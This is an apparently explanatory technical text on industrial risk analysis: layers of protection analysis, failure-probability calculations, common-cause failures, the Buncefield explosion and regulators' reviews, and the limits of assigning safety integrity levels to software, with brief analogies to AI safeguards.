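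Most of the things that make accidents at a plant less likely don't belong in the table. To count as an independent protection layer, a safeguard must be specific to the hazard, independent of the cause and of the other layers, dependable, and auditable. HSE and CCPS use a shorter list of effectiveness, independence and auditability.

A safeguard has to be specific to the accident being analysed. For example, a wall around a fuel tank can count in a LOPA about pollution because it holds spilled petrol and may keep it out of the groundwater. The same wall doesn't count in a LOPA about an explosion, since it can't stop a cloud of petrol vapour from forming.

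A layer must also be able to detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time, all without help. HSE therefore does not accept a level detector with an alarm as a complete layer, even if the detector is separate from the ordinary gauge. The layer must include the operator who hears the alarm and a valve or pump the operator can use to stop the flow before the tank overflows.

A safeguard is dependable if it will work often enough to justify the PFD in the table, and auditable if the company can check through tests, inspections and records that it still does. HSE wants companies to ask how a layer's performance could get worse, what checks would reveal this, and how often to do them. For layers that depend on people, the checks include emergency exercises.

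In the simplest form of LOPA, two safeguards that share any component count as one. HSE also permits "sufficient" rather than complete independence, but only if the company supports it with a detailed analysis of how each part could fail.

Suppose an alarm has a PFD of 0.1, a trip has a PFD of 0.01, and both rely on the same level sensor. Multiplying the two gives a combined PFD of 0.001. But if the sensor fails on one demand in 200, the alarm and the trip fail together at least that often, so the true combined PFD is at least 0.005. The simple rule is to credit only the trip, at 0.01. If the faulty sensor caused the tank to overfill, neither safeguard can be credited.

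HSE's most cautious rule gives no credit for an operator's response to an alarm if the same operator caused the problem, on the assumption that a person who has just made a mistake may not correct it. In the hydrocarbon example, if the operator at start-up also had to respond to the alarm, the alarm's entry in the second row would change from 0.1 to 1, the total would rise to 0.0003 and the trip would need a PFD of 0.0033 instead of 0.0083. A company can claim some credit for the operator's chance to recover from the mistake, but only with an analysis by a human reliability specialist.

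Having a second person check the work helps less than one might expect. HSE warns that operators can be reluctant to check each other, or may assume that an experienced colleague has done the job properly. Chambers gives a field operator's check a PFD of 0.1, but that operator has a separate way to read the level and can stop the filling.

Staff training isn't a layer, because it can't detect high pressure or open a valve. It makes operators less likely to cause an overflow and more likely to respond properly to an alarm. The team should already have included these effects when it estimated those probabilities, so a separate factor for training would count the same benefit twice. HSE takes the same view of software that reminds operators when to stop filling.

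Some jobs have no protection layers other than people. Beedle's example is purging flammable vapour from equipment once a year before workers enter. With a 1% chance of a mistake, a 50% chance of ignition and a worker always present, the frequency of a death is 0.005 a year. Meeting a limit of once in 100,000 years would require another safeguard with a PFD of 0.002, and the company has little to add except more procedural checks. Beedle thinks LOPA is the wrong tool here and that a close study of the task would be more useful.

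### The limit on the ordinary control system

Under IEC 61511, a LOPA can assign the ordinary control system a PFD no lower than 0.1, however well the system has performed. Lundteigen's reason for this limit is that nobody can argue that such a system is more reliable than the minimum for a safety function.

A related limit sets the lowest failure rate a company may assume for the system, and HSE explains it by how companies maintain the system. Staff may make small changes to the hardware or software without the review that safety equipment would get, so a good record may not describe the system as it is now. The company must still justify the figure it uses, and the system may actually fail more often than the limit.

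The limit can be severe. In Beedle's example, the operators might use the pressure controller to vent the vessel every six weeks, so they would discover a fault within that time. Given 0.1 dangerous failures a year, Beedle calculates a PFD of 0.1 × 6/52, or about 0.01, but the value entered in the table still has to be 0.1.

Protective equipment outside the control system is treated the same way if it doesn't conform to IEC 61511. Chambers's fuel tank has a separate automatic trip for very high levels, but the trip doesn't conform, so it too gets only 0.1.

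HSE lets an analysis credit the control system with at most two protective functions against any one cause, such as a controller and an alarm, and with only one if the cause is a failure of the control system. These functions must be independent enough of each other and of the failure, and some companies never credit more than one.

This rule may be more useful than the calculations around it to developers of AI safeguards who lack failure-rate data. Engineers agreed on a modest figure for equipment whose development and maintenance they couldn't vouch for, and they don't improve that figure after a run of good results.

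### Conditional modifiers

Conditional modifiers are controversial because they aren't designed to protect people. An empty area around a vessel makes a rupture less likely to kill someone, but doesn't make the rupture itself less likely. Some engineers call such modifiers "lucky factors" and refuse to use them.

Without the modifiers, the total in Beedle's example rises from 0.00012 to 0.00102 a year, and the trip needs SIL 3 instead of SIL 2. Beedle argues that leaving modifiers out to be cautious can backfire. A worker who lights a fired heater always stands next to it with a flame, so the heater's modifiers are 1 anyway. Ignoring the modifiers for a remote vessel makes it look 10 to 100 times more dangerous relative to the heater, and the company may spend its money on the vessel first. This is a good argument for using modifiers, though it depends on people estimating them honestly.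 Beedle also recommends reviewing any LOPA in which modifiers provide more than 20 to 30% of the total risk reduction.

Modifiers must be independent too. If a site's procedures send operators to investigate a suspected leak, someone is much more likely to be near the tank during an accident than the 10% of the time a team might calculate from patrol schedules. Responding emergency vehicles may also ignite the vapour. HSE points out that weather and occupancy are linked as well. The Buncefield cloud formed in calm, stable air, which mostly occurs between late afternoon and early morning, so a team that includes a modifier for such weather should normally use the night-time number of people on site.

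### Assessing causes one at a time

A HAZOP often lists each cause on a separate line, and the worksheet in the CCPS book has space for only one cause. The book covers adding several scenarios together only in a chapter on advanced topics. As a result, some teams do a separate LOPA for each cause and design the safety function for the worst one.

Chambers shows what this can miss, using the example of a fuel tank whose overflow could cause an explosion like the one at Buncefield. The figures are typical of studies that companies have submitted to the regulator. The limit on the explosion's frequency is once in ten million years because it could kill people outside the site. The table gives the frequency of the explosion with the existing layers and modifiers, and the PFD that an additional safety function would need.

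| Cause | Explosions per year | Required PFD | Required SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level gauge sticks or reads low | 0.0000033 | 0.030 | 1 |
| Operators select the wrong tank | 0.0000060 | 0.017 | 1 |
| Operators miscalculate the free space | 0.0000060 | 0.017 | 1 |
| Ship delivers too much fuel | 0.0000060 | 0.017 | 1 |
| Inlet valve stays open | 0.00000066 | 0.15 | none |
| All causes together | 0.000022 | 0.0046 | 2 |

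The worst single cause requires only SIL 1, but all five together require SIL 2. A function with a PFD of 0.017 would meet the limit for each cause taken separately, but explosions would be almost four times as frequent as the limit allows.

Some teams make a worse mistake by assessing only one line of the HAZOP without looking for other causes. If that line were the inlet valve, they would conclude that the tank didn't need a function with a SIL. Even a team that adds its causes correctly will underestimate the total if its list is incomplete. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) found this problem in studies from fuel storage sites.

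A developer could make the same mistake with the condition D × P ≤ T for an AI model. If criminals could cause a given harm either by jailbreaking a deployed model or by stealing it, the developer has to calculate D × P for each route and compare the sum with T. If the safeguard on each route only just met the tolerance, the two routes together would allow the harm at twice the tolerated frequency.

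Assessing each cause separately misses more of the risk when the causes contribute more evenly. In Beedle's example, the failed level control accounts for five-sixths of the total. Assessed alone, it would require a PFD of 0.01, close to the 0.0083 required for both causes together. For the fuel tank, three causes contribute equally and a fourth adds about half as much as each of them, so no single cause accounts for much more than a quarter of the risk.

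## Where industrial failure probabilities come from

Engineers calculate that a relief valve has a PFD of, for example, 0.01 from how often valves of that kind develop hidden faults and how often staff test them. They cannot measure the figure by watching a single valve, because the plant may need the valve only once in several years.

### Failure rates

A failure rate is the number of failures per hour of operation. Engineers usually assume that it is constant, so a working device is as likely to fail in its fifth year as in its second. Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Reliability and Safety Analysis* that this assumption holds only for the middle of a device's life. New devices fail more often because of manufacturing and installation defects, and old ones because they wear out. Electronics fit the assumption fairly well. Valves and other mechanical parts degrade, so engineers treat their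 rate as constant for a limited period, then re-estimate it. If the rate keeps rising despite maintenance, they overhaul or replace the device.

Only dangerous failures, which stop the safety function from working, count towards the PFD. Automatic diagnostics find some of them almost at once, and staff can often repair these within hours. The rest, called dangerous undetected failures, stay hidden until a test or a real emergency.

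Undetected failures matter far more than detected ones. In one of Lundteigen's examples, a sensor has three detected dangerous failures per million hours and one undetected. With eight-hour repairs and a yearly test, the detected failures add only about 0.00002 to a PFD of 0.0044. They would add much more on the seabed, where it can take months to retrieve and replace equipment.

### From a failure rate to a PFD

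A proof test is a periodic check in which staff make the function act, for example by closing a valve, to find faults that nobody would otherwise notice. Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures per hour and τ the number of hours between tests. The probability that the device has failed by time t after a test is

F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

While λt is below about 0.1, this is very close to λt. The probability therefore rises in almost a straight line, from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next. The average height of such a line is half its final height, so

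PFD ≈ λτ ÷ 2

If a device has one dangerous undetected failure per million hours and is tested every year (8,760 hours), λτ is 0.00876 and the PFD is about 0.0044, which is in the range for SIL 2. Such devices would spend an average of 38 hours a year each in a failed state that nobody has noticed. Testing twice a year would halve that time.

The formula assumes that each test finds every hidden fault and leaves the device as good as new, but real tests miss some faults. Lundteigen points out that staff can test shutdown valves individually, but often can't shut down a whole plant to check whether all the valves close together. If the hydraulic supply is too weak to move them all at once, the individual tests won't reveal it.

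Suppose the yearly test finds 90% of hidden faults and staff replace the device after ten years. The faults the test finds contribute 0.9 × 0.00438 = 0.0039 to the PFD. The other 10% can stay hidden for up to ten years (87,600 hours), so they contribute 0.1 × 0.000001 × 87,600 ÷ 2 = 0.0044. The total is 0.0083, almost double the figure for a perfect test.

### Two devices and the beta factor

A plant can add a second identical device so that either one is enough to prevent the accident. If the two fail independently, the probability that both have failed by time t is about (λt)², and its average between tests is

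PFD ≈ (λτ)² ÷ 3

For the device above, this is 0.000026, which is in the range for SIL 4. Multiplying the two average PFDs would give 0.000019, which is too low. Staff test both devices at the same time, so the probability that each has failed is highest at the same point, just before the next test.

This small correction is unimportant compared with common-cause failures, in which both devices fail for one shared reason. Corrosion might attack both valves, or the same technician might adjust both sensors wrongly. Engineers usually represent such failures with a beta factor (β), the fraction of a device's failures that come from a shared cause. They apply the formula for two devices to the independent failures and the formula for one device to the shared ones, since a second device is no help against those:

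PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)² ÷ 3 + βλτ ÷ 2

With β at 10%, the first term is 0.00002 and the second is 0.00044, so the PFD is about 0.00046, eighteen times the figure for independent failures. The second device makes the function about ten times as reliable, compared with 170 times if failures were independent. The pair falls in the range for SIL 3.

Adding more copies of the device has almost no further benefit. The table uses the same failure rate and yearly test, and assumes that one working device is enough. The figures for independent failures and for a β of 5% are Lundteigen's, and the last column uses the same method with a β of 10%.

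| Identical devices | PFD if failures are independent | PFD with β = 5% | PFD with β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0044 | 0.0044 | 0.0044 |
| 2 | 0.000026 | 0.00024 | 0.00046 |
| 3 | 0.00000017 | 0.00022 | 0.00044 |
| 4 | 0.0000000012 | 0.00022 | 0.00044 |

The model overstates the PFD for three or more devices because it assumes a shared cause always disables all of them. One Norwegian method therefore halves the shared-cause contribution for a set of three. Even with this correction, adding the third device reduces the PFD only to about 0.00011, compared with 0.00000017 if the devices failed independently.

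A complete safety function needs a sensor, a controller and a valve, and it fails if any of these fails, so engineers add up the three PFDs. Lundteigen calculates the PFD of a function with three sensors (two must work), one controller and two valves (one must close). If no failures share a cause, the PFD is 0.00075, in the SIL 3 range. With a β of 5% for the sensors and 10% for the valves, it is 0.0022, which is only SIL 2. Shared valve failures account for more than half of that total.

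The beta factor therefore often determines the result, but it is much harder to estimate than a failure rate because common-cause failures are rare. Some engineers take it from a handbook, whose values may be partly expert judgement. Others use a checklist, which they can fill in without counting any failures. One from a machinery standard gives points if, for example, the cables of the two devices run separately, the devices use different physical principles, or the designers understand common-cause failures. A score of 35 or less out of 100 means a β of 10%, and a score above 85 means 1%.

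Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, counted common cause failures in about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and discussed the failures with the staff. They recommended beta factors of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's 2013 handbook. For shutdown valves, the value rose from 5% to 12%, which would more than double the PFD of the pair in the example above, from 0.00024 to 0.00055.

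The installations also differed greatly, with some having no common-cause failures in certain types of equipment and others having very many, so an average beta factor may not describe any particular plant well. Hauge and colleagues conclude that earlier calculations for duplicated equipment may have been too optimistic. These findings come from an industry with decades of experience and unusually good records. AI safeguards can also share weaknesses, but no handbook lists a beta factor for them.

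### Handbooks and manufacturers' figures

Failure rates for a new plant come mostly from manufacturers and data handbooks. A manufacturer's figure describes one product and often comes from laboratory tests, some customer feedback and an analysis of the product's parts. A handbook figure covers a whole type of equipment, such as pressure sensors, and may combine operating records from many sites.

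Failure rates from manufacturers and from operating experience can differ by a factor of 10 to 100. Lundteigen compares them for a widely used pressure sensor, the Rosemount 3051. Its manufacturer gives 32 to 41 dangerous undetected failures per billion hours. A Norwegian handbook based on the experience of several oil companies gives 2,000 for an average pressure sensor, about 50 to 60 times as many. If the sensor is tested yearly, the manufacturer's higher figure implies a PFD of 0.00018 and the handbook's implies 0.0088. An engineer could therefore place the sensor in the SIL 3 range or near the bottom of SIL 2, depending on the source they chose.

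Both figures may be correct, because manufacturers often leave out failures caused by poor installation or misuse and hear little from customers once the guarantee has expired. Their figures are useful for comparing products. Lundteigen considers the handbook more suitable for predicting failures at a plant, where both installation errors and bad components disable sensors.

### Updating the figures in operation

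Even good handbooks give failure data for other people's equipment. Vatn notes in *Procedures for updating test intervals based on experience data* that engineers have to calculate the PFD at the design stage from generic data, which may not reflect how the new equipment performs. IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 therefore require companies to keep checking the PFD once the plant is running.

Lundteigen describes how failure rates are updated during operation, a process that follows the *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023) from SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute. Staff find faults during tests, through alarms, or by chance during other work, and record them in the maintenance system. A specialist then decides which faults were dangerous and undetected, and uses those to recalculate the failure rate and the probability of failure on demand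 (PFD). Because a single valve fails too rarely to give a useful rate, engineers pool data from comparable devices, as *New method for updating failure rates and proof test intervals* recommends.

In one example, a plant has 35 similar valves and finds one dangerous undetected failure in three years. The valves have operated for 35 × 3 × 8,760 = 919,800 hours in total, so the estimated rate is 1 ÷ 919,800 failures per hour, or about 1.1 per million hours.

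The estimate is uncertain because it is based on only one failure. The upper end of its 70% confidence interval is 3.67 per million hours, more than three times the estimate. IEC 61511 calls for a cautious value of this kind, but Lundteigen thinks it would be excessive for such a small sample and could lead the plant to test the valves more often than necessary. Even if none of the valves had failed in the three years, the same formula would give an upper limit of about 2.1 per million hours.

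Engineers can also combine the plant's record with their earlier estimate of the failure rate. Suppose they expected 2 failures per million hours and considered 3 a cautious figure. In the Bayesian method that Lundteigen uses, this estimate has the same weight as a record of 4 failures in 2 million hours. Adding the plant's own record gives 5 failures in about 2.92 million hours, or 1.7 per million hours. As the plant's operating hours increase, its record gradually outweighs the initial estimate.

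If the new PFD is too high, the plant can shorten the test interval. Suppose the plant finds from its records that a device fails three times per million hours instead of once. With a yearly test, its PFD is 0.013, which no longer meets SIL 2. Testing every four months brings it back to 0.0044. If the equipment fails less often than expected, the plant can test less often and save money.

More frequent tests shorten the time a failure stays hidden but don't make the device fail less often, so Lundteigen advises plants to also consider replacing equipment that keeps performing worse than expected.

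Calculated failure probabilities depend on ordinary administrative work. Hauge and Lundteigen (2008), in *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase*, report that a plant's safety analysis sometimes assumes one test interval while its maintenance schedule contains another. The calculated PFD then doesn't describe the plant as it is operated.

### The Buncefield explosion

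The explosion at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, shows how testing a safeguard can disable it. On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into a tank with two kinds of protection against overfilling. A gauge displayed the level in the control room and could trigger three alarms. A separate switch was supposed to sound another alarm and close the inlet valves if the petrol rose too high.

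The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a report by Britain's regulators for major accident hazards, describes how the gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. The tank kept filling, but the displayed level stayed below all three alarm points, so no alarm sounded. The switch also failed. Petrol began to spill from the roof at 5:37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded shortly after 6:00. More than 40 people were injured, though nobody died, and the fire lasted five days.

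Staff tested the switch by moving a lever, which then had to be padlocked in the working position. The supplier never explained this to the company that installed and maintained the switch, and that company's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering. They didn't fit the padlock, and after the periodic tests they left the lever either in the inoperable position or free to fall into it.

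The PFD formula sets the probability of failure to zero after every test, but at Buncefield the probability after a test was closer to one. A more accurate failure rate for the switch's components would not have helped, because the fault came from the switch's design and from information the supplier failed to pass on. Systematic failures like this need different treatment from random breakdowns.

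The gauge had stuck intermittently since staff serviced the tank in August, but neither the site's managers nor the maintenance contractor responded effectively. The COMAH Competent Authority lists inadequate fault logging among the underlying causes, and a plant can't correct an optimistic failure rate without proper fault records.

### The 2009 review

The Buncefield investigators recommended that fuel companies use agreed methods to work out the SIL their overfill protection needed. A group of regulators and industry representatives suggested LOPA, and companies began sending their studies to HSE. HSE passed 15 of them to its research laboratory, where Chambers and colleagues examined seven in detail and tabulated the figures from all 15, without naming the companies. They took the site descriptions at face value and acknowledge that some of their comments may therefore be wrong.

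The most common problem, found in all 15 studies, was that teams had copied values from the tables in IEC 61511 without adequately showing that they applied to the site. The standard offers these values only as suggested ranges. Many of the copied values were probabilities of human error, which can vary widely with the site and the task.

Several studies used a limit from IEC 61511 as if it were a measured failure rate. They assumed that their tank gauges had exactly one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, the lowest rate that can be assumed for an ordinary control system under the standard, with no evidence that the gauges were that reliable. One study, from Company A, then multiplied that rate by a 10% chance that the operator would miss the fault, which took it below the limit.

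Company A also shows how multiplication can produce an implausibly small number. It received 14 shiploads of ethanol a year and estimated how often a ship would bring too much. It multiplied 14 by 0.001 for excess fuel on board, 0.001 for a mistake by the outside inspector and 0.1 for a lapse by the operator watching the transfer, and got 0.0000014 a year, or once in about 700,000 years. This assumes that the mistakes are independent, and the study may have credited the same operator again as a protection layer.

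The review found several other kinds of double counting. Company A put the chance that someone would be near the tank at 0.1, then put the chance that the accident would kill anyone at 0.1 as well, because few people were on site. The first figure already accounted for the small number of people, and the second should have assumed that someone was there. By the study's arithmetic, the accident would happen less often than the company's limit of once in a million years even before any protection layers were counted. The reviewers thought the estimate was probably too low and wanted a detailed check.

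Many studies failed to show that their protection layers were independent, and the same level sensor or controller often appeared to be part of more than one layer. Company G counted the failure of its gauge as a cause of overfilling, then credited the same gauge's alarms as protection against overfilling. It also reduced its risk estimate by a factor of five for staff training and a factor of two for fire alarms and emergency procedures, although neither reduction belongs in a LOPA.

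Company B took credit for two leak detectors that it didn't have but might install. Staff walked around its site every two hours, so the chance that they would miss a leak for half an hour was 0.75. The study counted the detectors and used 0.019, about 40 times lower.

With inputs this uncertain, a team should recalculate the result with different values to see whether the conclusion changes. Only one of the 15 studies included such a sensitivity analysis, and it varied just one input.

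The total frequency of initiating events ranged from about 0.0002 a year at Company A to 12 a year at Company B, a factor of about 50,000. The gap is larger than any error in the studies, because Company B made 192 transfers a year, far more than Company A, and because the companies drew the line between causes and safeguards in different places. Company A included several human checks in its frequencies, while Company B mostly counted errors before anyone had a chance to catch them. Company B's higher total was better supported. The reviewers found its estimates of human error reasonable because they came from an analysis of the site's own working conditions.

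Despite these faults, 11 of the 15 studies recommended adding or upgrading to a system with a SIL, which the reviewers considered sensible given the problems they had found. Three concluded that the existing protection was enough. The review can't show how often either conclusion was right, because the reviewers checked the studies against the standard and good practice, not against later failures at the sites.

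### The second review

The Process Safety Leadership Group, which succeeded the group that had suggested LOPA, took these findings into account in its 2009 fuel storage guidance, which explains how to do a LOPA for these tanks. Regulators then asked for new studies of the 50 British sites with such tanks. Chambers and Pearson (2011) report in *A discussion of some common pitfalls in the application* that many of the old problems came back, including unsuitable data, shared components and double counting.

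In one of the new studies, an operator read the tank gauge and a colleague confirmed the reading by dipping the tank. The team gave each of them a 0.001 chance of error and multiplied the two figures to get a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake. HSE's specialists regard 0.001 as very low even for one operator and want strong evidence for it. Multiplying the figures also assumes that the two people's errors are independent, even though they work at the same site. No study listed a specialist in human error among its participants.

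Other teams used real data that didn't apply to their case. Several justified a low chance that petrol vapour would ignite by citing a well-known report on fires and explosions, but its data came from blowouts on offshore platforms. An engineer at another company didn't know where its error probabilities came from and said it had always used the same ones.

Chambers and Pearson recall that in 2006 most evidence consisted of an engineer's statement citing a single source. Some of the newer studies supported their figures better, and they hope the guidance was the reason. Chambers and Pearson don't count the faults in either set of studies, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

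Fuel storage should be a favourable case for LOPA. The equipment is familiar, failure databases exist, and the companies knew that a regulator would read their work. The studies show that people can misuse even good data, but a PFD calculated from a plant's own careful records may still be useful. Even with failure rates for their safeguards, AI developers would have to show that those rates applied to their own models and users.

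Under the guidance, companies should support every number with evidence, preferably from their own site, and explain why any published figure applies there. They can credit a second person's check only if it is a formal, independent and effective part of the procedure and leaves an auditable record. Chambers and Pearson warn that two databases that agree may not be independent evidence, because one may have copied the other. Where evidence is uncertain or missing, they want companies to use conservative values.

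## How functional safety treats software and AI

Handbooks can list failure rates for valves and sensors because such parts corrode, jam and burn out. Software doesn't wear out, but a fault in a program is there from the day it is written and causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it recur. Engineers call this a systematic failure. The term also covers failures caused by mistakes in specification and hardware design, such as that of the Buncefield switch, which stopped working without its padlock.

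Carrone gives the example of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded in June 1996, about 39 seconds into its flight sequence. The guidance computer shut down when its software tried to convert a number into a format too small to hold it. The rocket had a backup guidance computer, which would have made it much safer against random, independent breakdowns, but the backup ran the same program and shut down for the same reason.

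It can still make sense to give a program a failure probability. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that a program is either correct or incorrect, but its inputs vary unpredictably, so its failures look random from outside. If it fails on a fraction p of inputs, the probability of at least one failure in n inputs is

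1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A program that fails on one input in a million and receives ten inputs a second has about a 3.5% chance of failing within an hour. This figure depends on the inputs as much as on the program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observe that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. At the time, nobody could predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

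### Required methods

When programmable controllers began to replace electrical relays in the 1980s, many engineers doubted they were suitable for safety functions, partly because software faults could stay hidden for a long time. According to *SILs and Software* (Bishop, 2005), HSE introduced the idea of a level of safety integrity for such equipment because people thought probabilities could not describe systematic failures. The level indicated which development methods were appropriate. IEC 61508 later attached failure rates to the levels.

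Lundteigen reproduces parts of the tables that assign methods to SILs. The first four rows below come from the standard's requirements for system design and the last two from its requirements for software.

| Method | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal rules for running the project | M, low | M, low | M, medium | M, high |
| Written records of all development work | M, low | M, low | M, medium | M, high |
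| Division into small modules with well-defined connections | HR, low | HR, low | HR, medium | HR, high |
| Formal methods (mathematical specification) | – | R, low | R, medium | R, high |
| Strongly typed programming language | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Systematic checking of error-prone parts of the language | – | – | HR | HR |

M means mandatory. HR means highly recommended, so a developer who leaves the method out must explain why. R means recommended, and the developer can use a similar method instead without explanation. "Low", "medium" and "high" indicate how effective the method must be at preventing and revealing faults. The developer must choose at least one method from a group that includes formal methods, checklists, simulation and inspections.

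Manufacturers turn these requirements into rules for their customers. The manual for one ABB safety controller allows a text-based programming language up to SIL 3, but without loops, and a language based on step-by-step charts only up to SIL 2. If a program breaks certain rules, the engineering software blocks it from loading onto the controller. Independent reviewers also check samples of the engineers' work against the standard before a plant starts up.

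### From methods to failure rates

Bishop notes that the standard only implies a connection between the methods for a SIL and the failure rate for the same SIL. The implied argument has three premises:

1. Stricter methods leave fewer faults in a program.
2. A program with fewer faults has fewer dangerous failures.
3. These effects are regular enough for each set of methods to correspond to a range of failure rates.

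If all three are true, a developer who can't measure a program's failure rate can use the strictness of the methods in its place.

Stricter methods plausibly leave fewer faults, but the number also depends on the size of the program. Bishop writes that good commercial practice can achieve three faults per thousand lines of code. At that rate, a program of a million lines might contain 3,000. Evidence on individual methods is also scarce. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain that nobody collects data on, for example, how often a property that developers have "proved" of a program turns out to be false.

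The number of faults in a program is a poor guide to how often it fails, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. In data on some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. Removing all of those would barely change the failure rate. Testers also tend to find the frequent faults first, so reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. In tests of a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units after 40 failures to 1,054 after 130. The program became less than four times as reliable after almost twelve times as much testing.

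The weakest premise is that methods correspond to particular failure rates. Bishop finds no technical basis for it and thinks any such link can at best hold on average. Johnson, in *Safety Integrity Levels*, calls the reasoning circular. Developers rely on a recommended process because they can't measure the software's failure rate, but without that rate they have no obvious way to tell whether the process worked.

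### Redmill's critique and the replies

*Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (Redmill, 2000) is mainly about how people use the levels. A developer who follows the SIL 3 process can validly claim only to have followed it, produced the appropriate evidence and had an assessment confirm this. That usually isn't enough to show that the software meets its target. Redmill gives an example of a false argument, taken from Hamilton and Rees, in which a developer reasons that the product is a SIL 3 system because the customer required SIL 3 and the team followed the SIL 3 process.

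Some suppliers make the opposite mistake. They calculate a low rate of dangerous failures and call the product SIL 2, although nobody has followed the SIL 2 process. A customer who hears that a system "is SIL 2" therefore has to ask whether the supplier means the failure rate or the process.

Redmill also warns against reusing software in a new application just because it has the right SIL. A small difference between the applications can be dangerous, as it was for Ariane 5, which reused guidance software from Ariane 4. A SIL also doesn't show whether a system has the particular qualities its users need. For example, it doesn't cover fast recovery, which mattered for an air traffic control system that Redmill mentions. The system crashed after a momentary loss of power and took about an hour to restart.

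Despite these problems, Redmill does not reject the levels. They set a target and make developers take more care with the most important functions, which would be worthwhile even if nobody could convert that care into a failure rate.

Bishop attempts the conversion by counting faults. Suppose a program has N dangerous faults before a test of T hours, and developers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure. A fault that causes frequent failures will almost certainly appear during the test, and one that almost never causes a failure does little harm if it remains. The worst fault is in between, with one expected failure per T hours. The failure rate after the test is then at most

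λ ≤ N ÷ (e × T)

where e is about 2.718. To meet the SIL 1 limit of one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours after 10,000 hours of testing, N can be at most 0.27. Bishop interprets a fraction as a probability, so there must be at least a 73% chance that the program has no dangerous faults at all. For SIL 4, the chance must be 99.97%.

Bishop then applies the formula to a real project that followed the SIL 1 methods. The program had 200,000 lines of new code. Developers found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and Bishop estimated from the trend that one or two dangerous faults remained. After 1,060 hours of final testing, the formula gave an average of at least 1,440 to 2,880 hours between dangerous failures. SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours. The system then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which is consistent with the estimate but far too short to show that it met SIL 1.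 The system was still safe enough for its purpose because measures outside the software limited the harm.

This is only one project, though Bishop considers its data fairly typical. The developer followed the required methods but could not show anything near the corresponding failure rate. The same process would have a better chance with a smaller program. For 10,000 lines, Bishop expects about 0.05 dangerous faults to remain, so the program would meet SIL 1 after 10,000 hours of testing.

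Littlewood and Strigini also interpret methods as evidence that a program may be free of faults. Inspection and formal proof, for example, aim to remove faults or show that there are none, so they support the claim that a program is probably perfect better than the claim that it fails once in 10,000 demands.

### The limits of testing

Developers can also measure reliability directly by running the program many times. If its probability of failure is p, it will pass n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

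(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the 95% upper bound. If p were any higher, fewer than one test series in twenty would end without a failure. The table gives the number of trials needed for each SIL in low-demand mode.

| SIL | PFD must be below | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | about 30 |
| 2 | 0.01 | about 300 |
| 3 | 0.001 | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | about 30,000 |

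The rule holds only if every failure is recognised and the trials are independent and representative of real demands. Three thousand nearly identical trials may provide little more information than one. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, so supporting a PFD of 0.001 takes about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000.

Fixing the fault doesn't restore the earlier result, because the fix may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain high confidence in the repaired program except by running it for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. The same problem affects records from real use. Exida, a company that certifies safety equipment, suggests 30 million operating hours in at least ten applications before a device counts as proven in use. A thousand devices would take 3.4 years to accumulate those hours. Lundteigen warns that a software upgrade can invalidate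 the data.

Thirty thousand trials are feasible if each takes a second. Systems that run continuously are much harder to test. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, it would fail about once in 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

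Some researchers hoped to avoid such long tests with reliability growth models, which estimate future reliability from how failures become rarer as developers fix faults. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed six faults. According to the model, the program would reach the target after testers removed 23 faults, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

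Butler and Finelli acknowledge an exception for systems that rarely receive an input and that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time before a failure at the same target falls to 16 days. Many emergency functions resemble this case. But they expect slow systems to take longer to process each input, and testers also need time to check each answer.

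Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion about passenger aircraft, where the limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. They don't consider this limit excessive, because even if a system met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. They write that if nobody can show that software meets its target, a company can deploy it with limited confidence or leave it out, or society can openly accept a less strict target.

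By 2011, faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but the targets had become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor needed a PFD of 0.0000001, and a newer reactor design needed one a hundred times lower. By the 3 ÷ n rule, the newer system would need three billion trials without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini point out that doubt then shifts to the test equipment, including the checker that decides whether each result is correct. A checker that misses one failure in a thousand might make no practical difference to a test for SIL 2, but an error shared by the checker and the program could invalidate all three billion trials.

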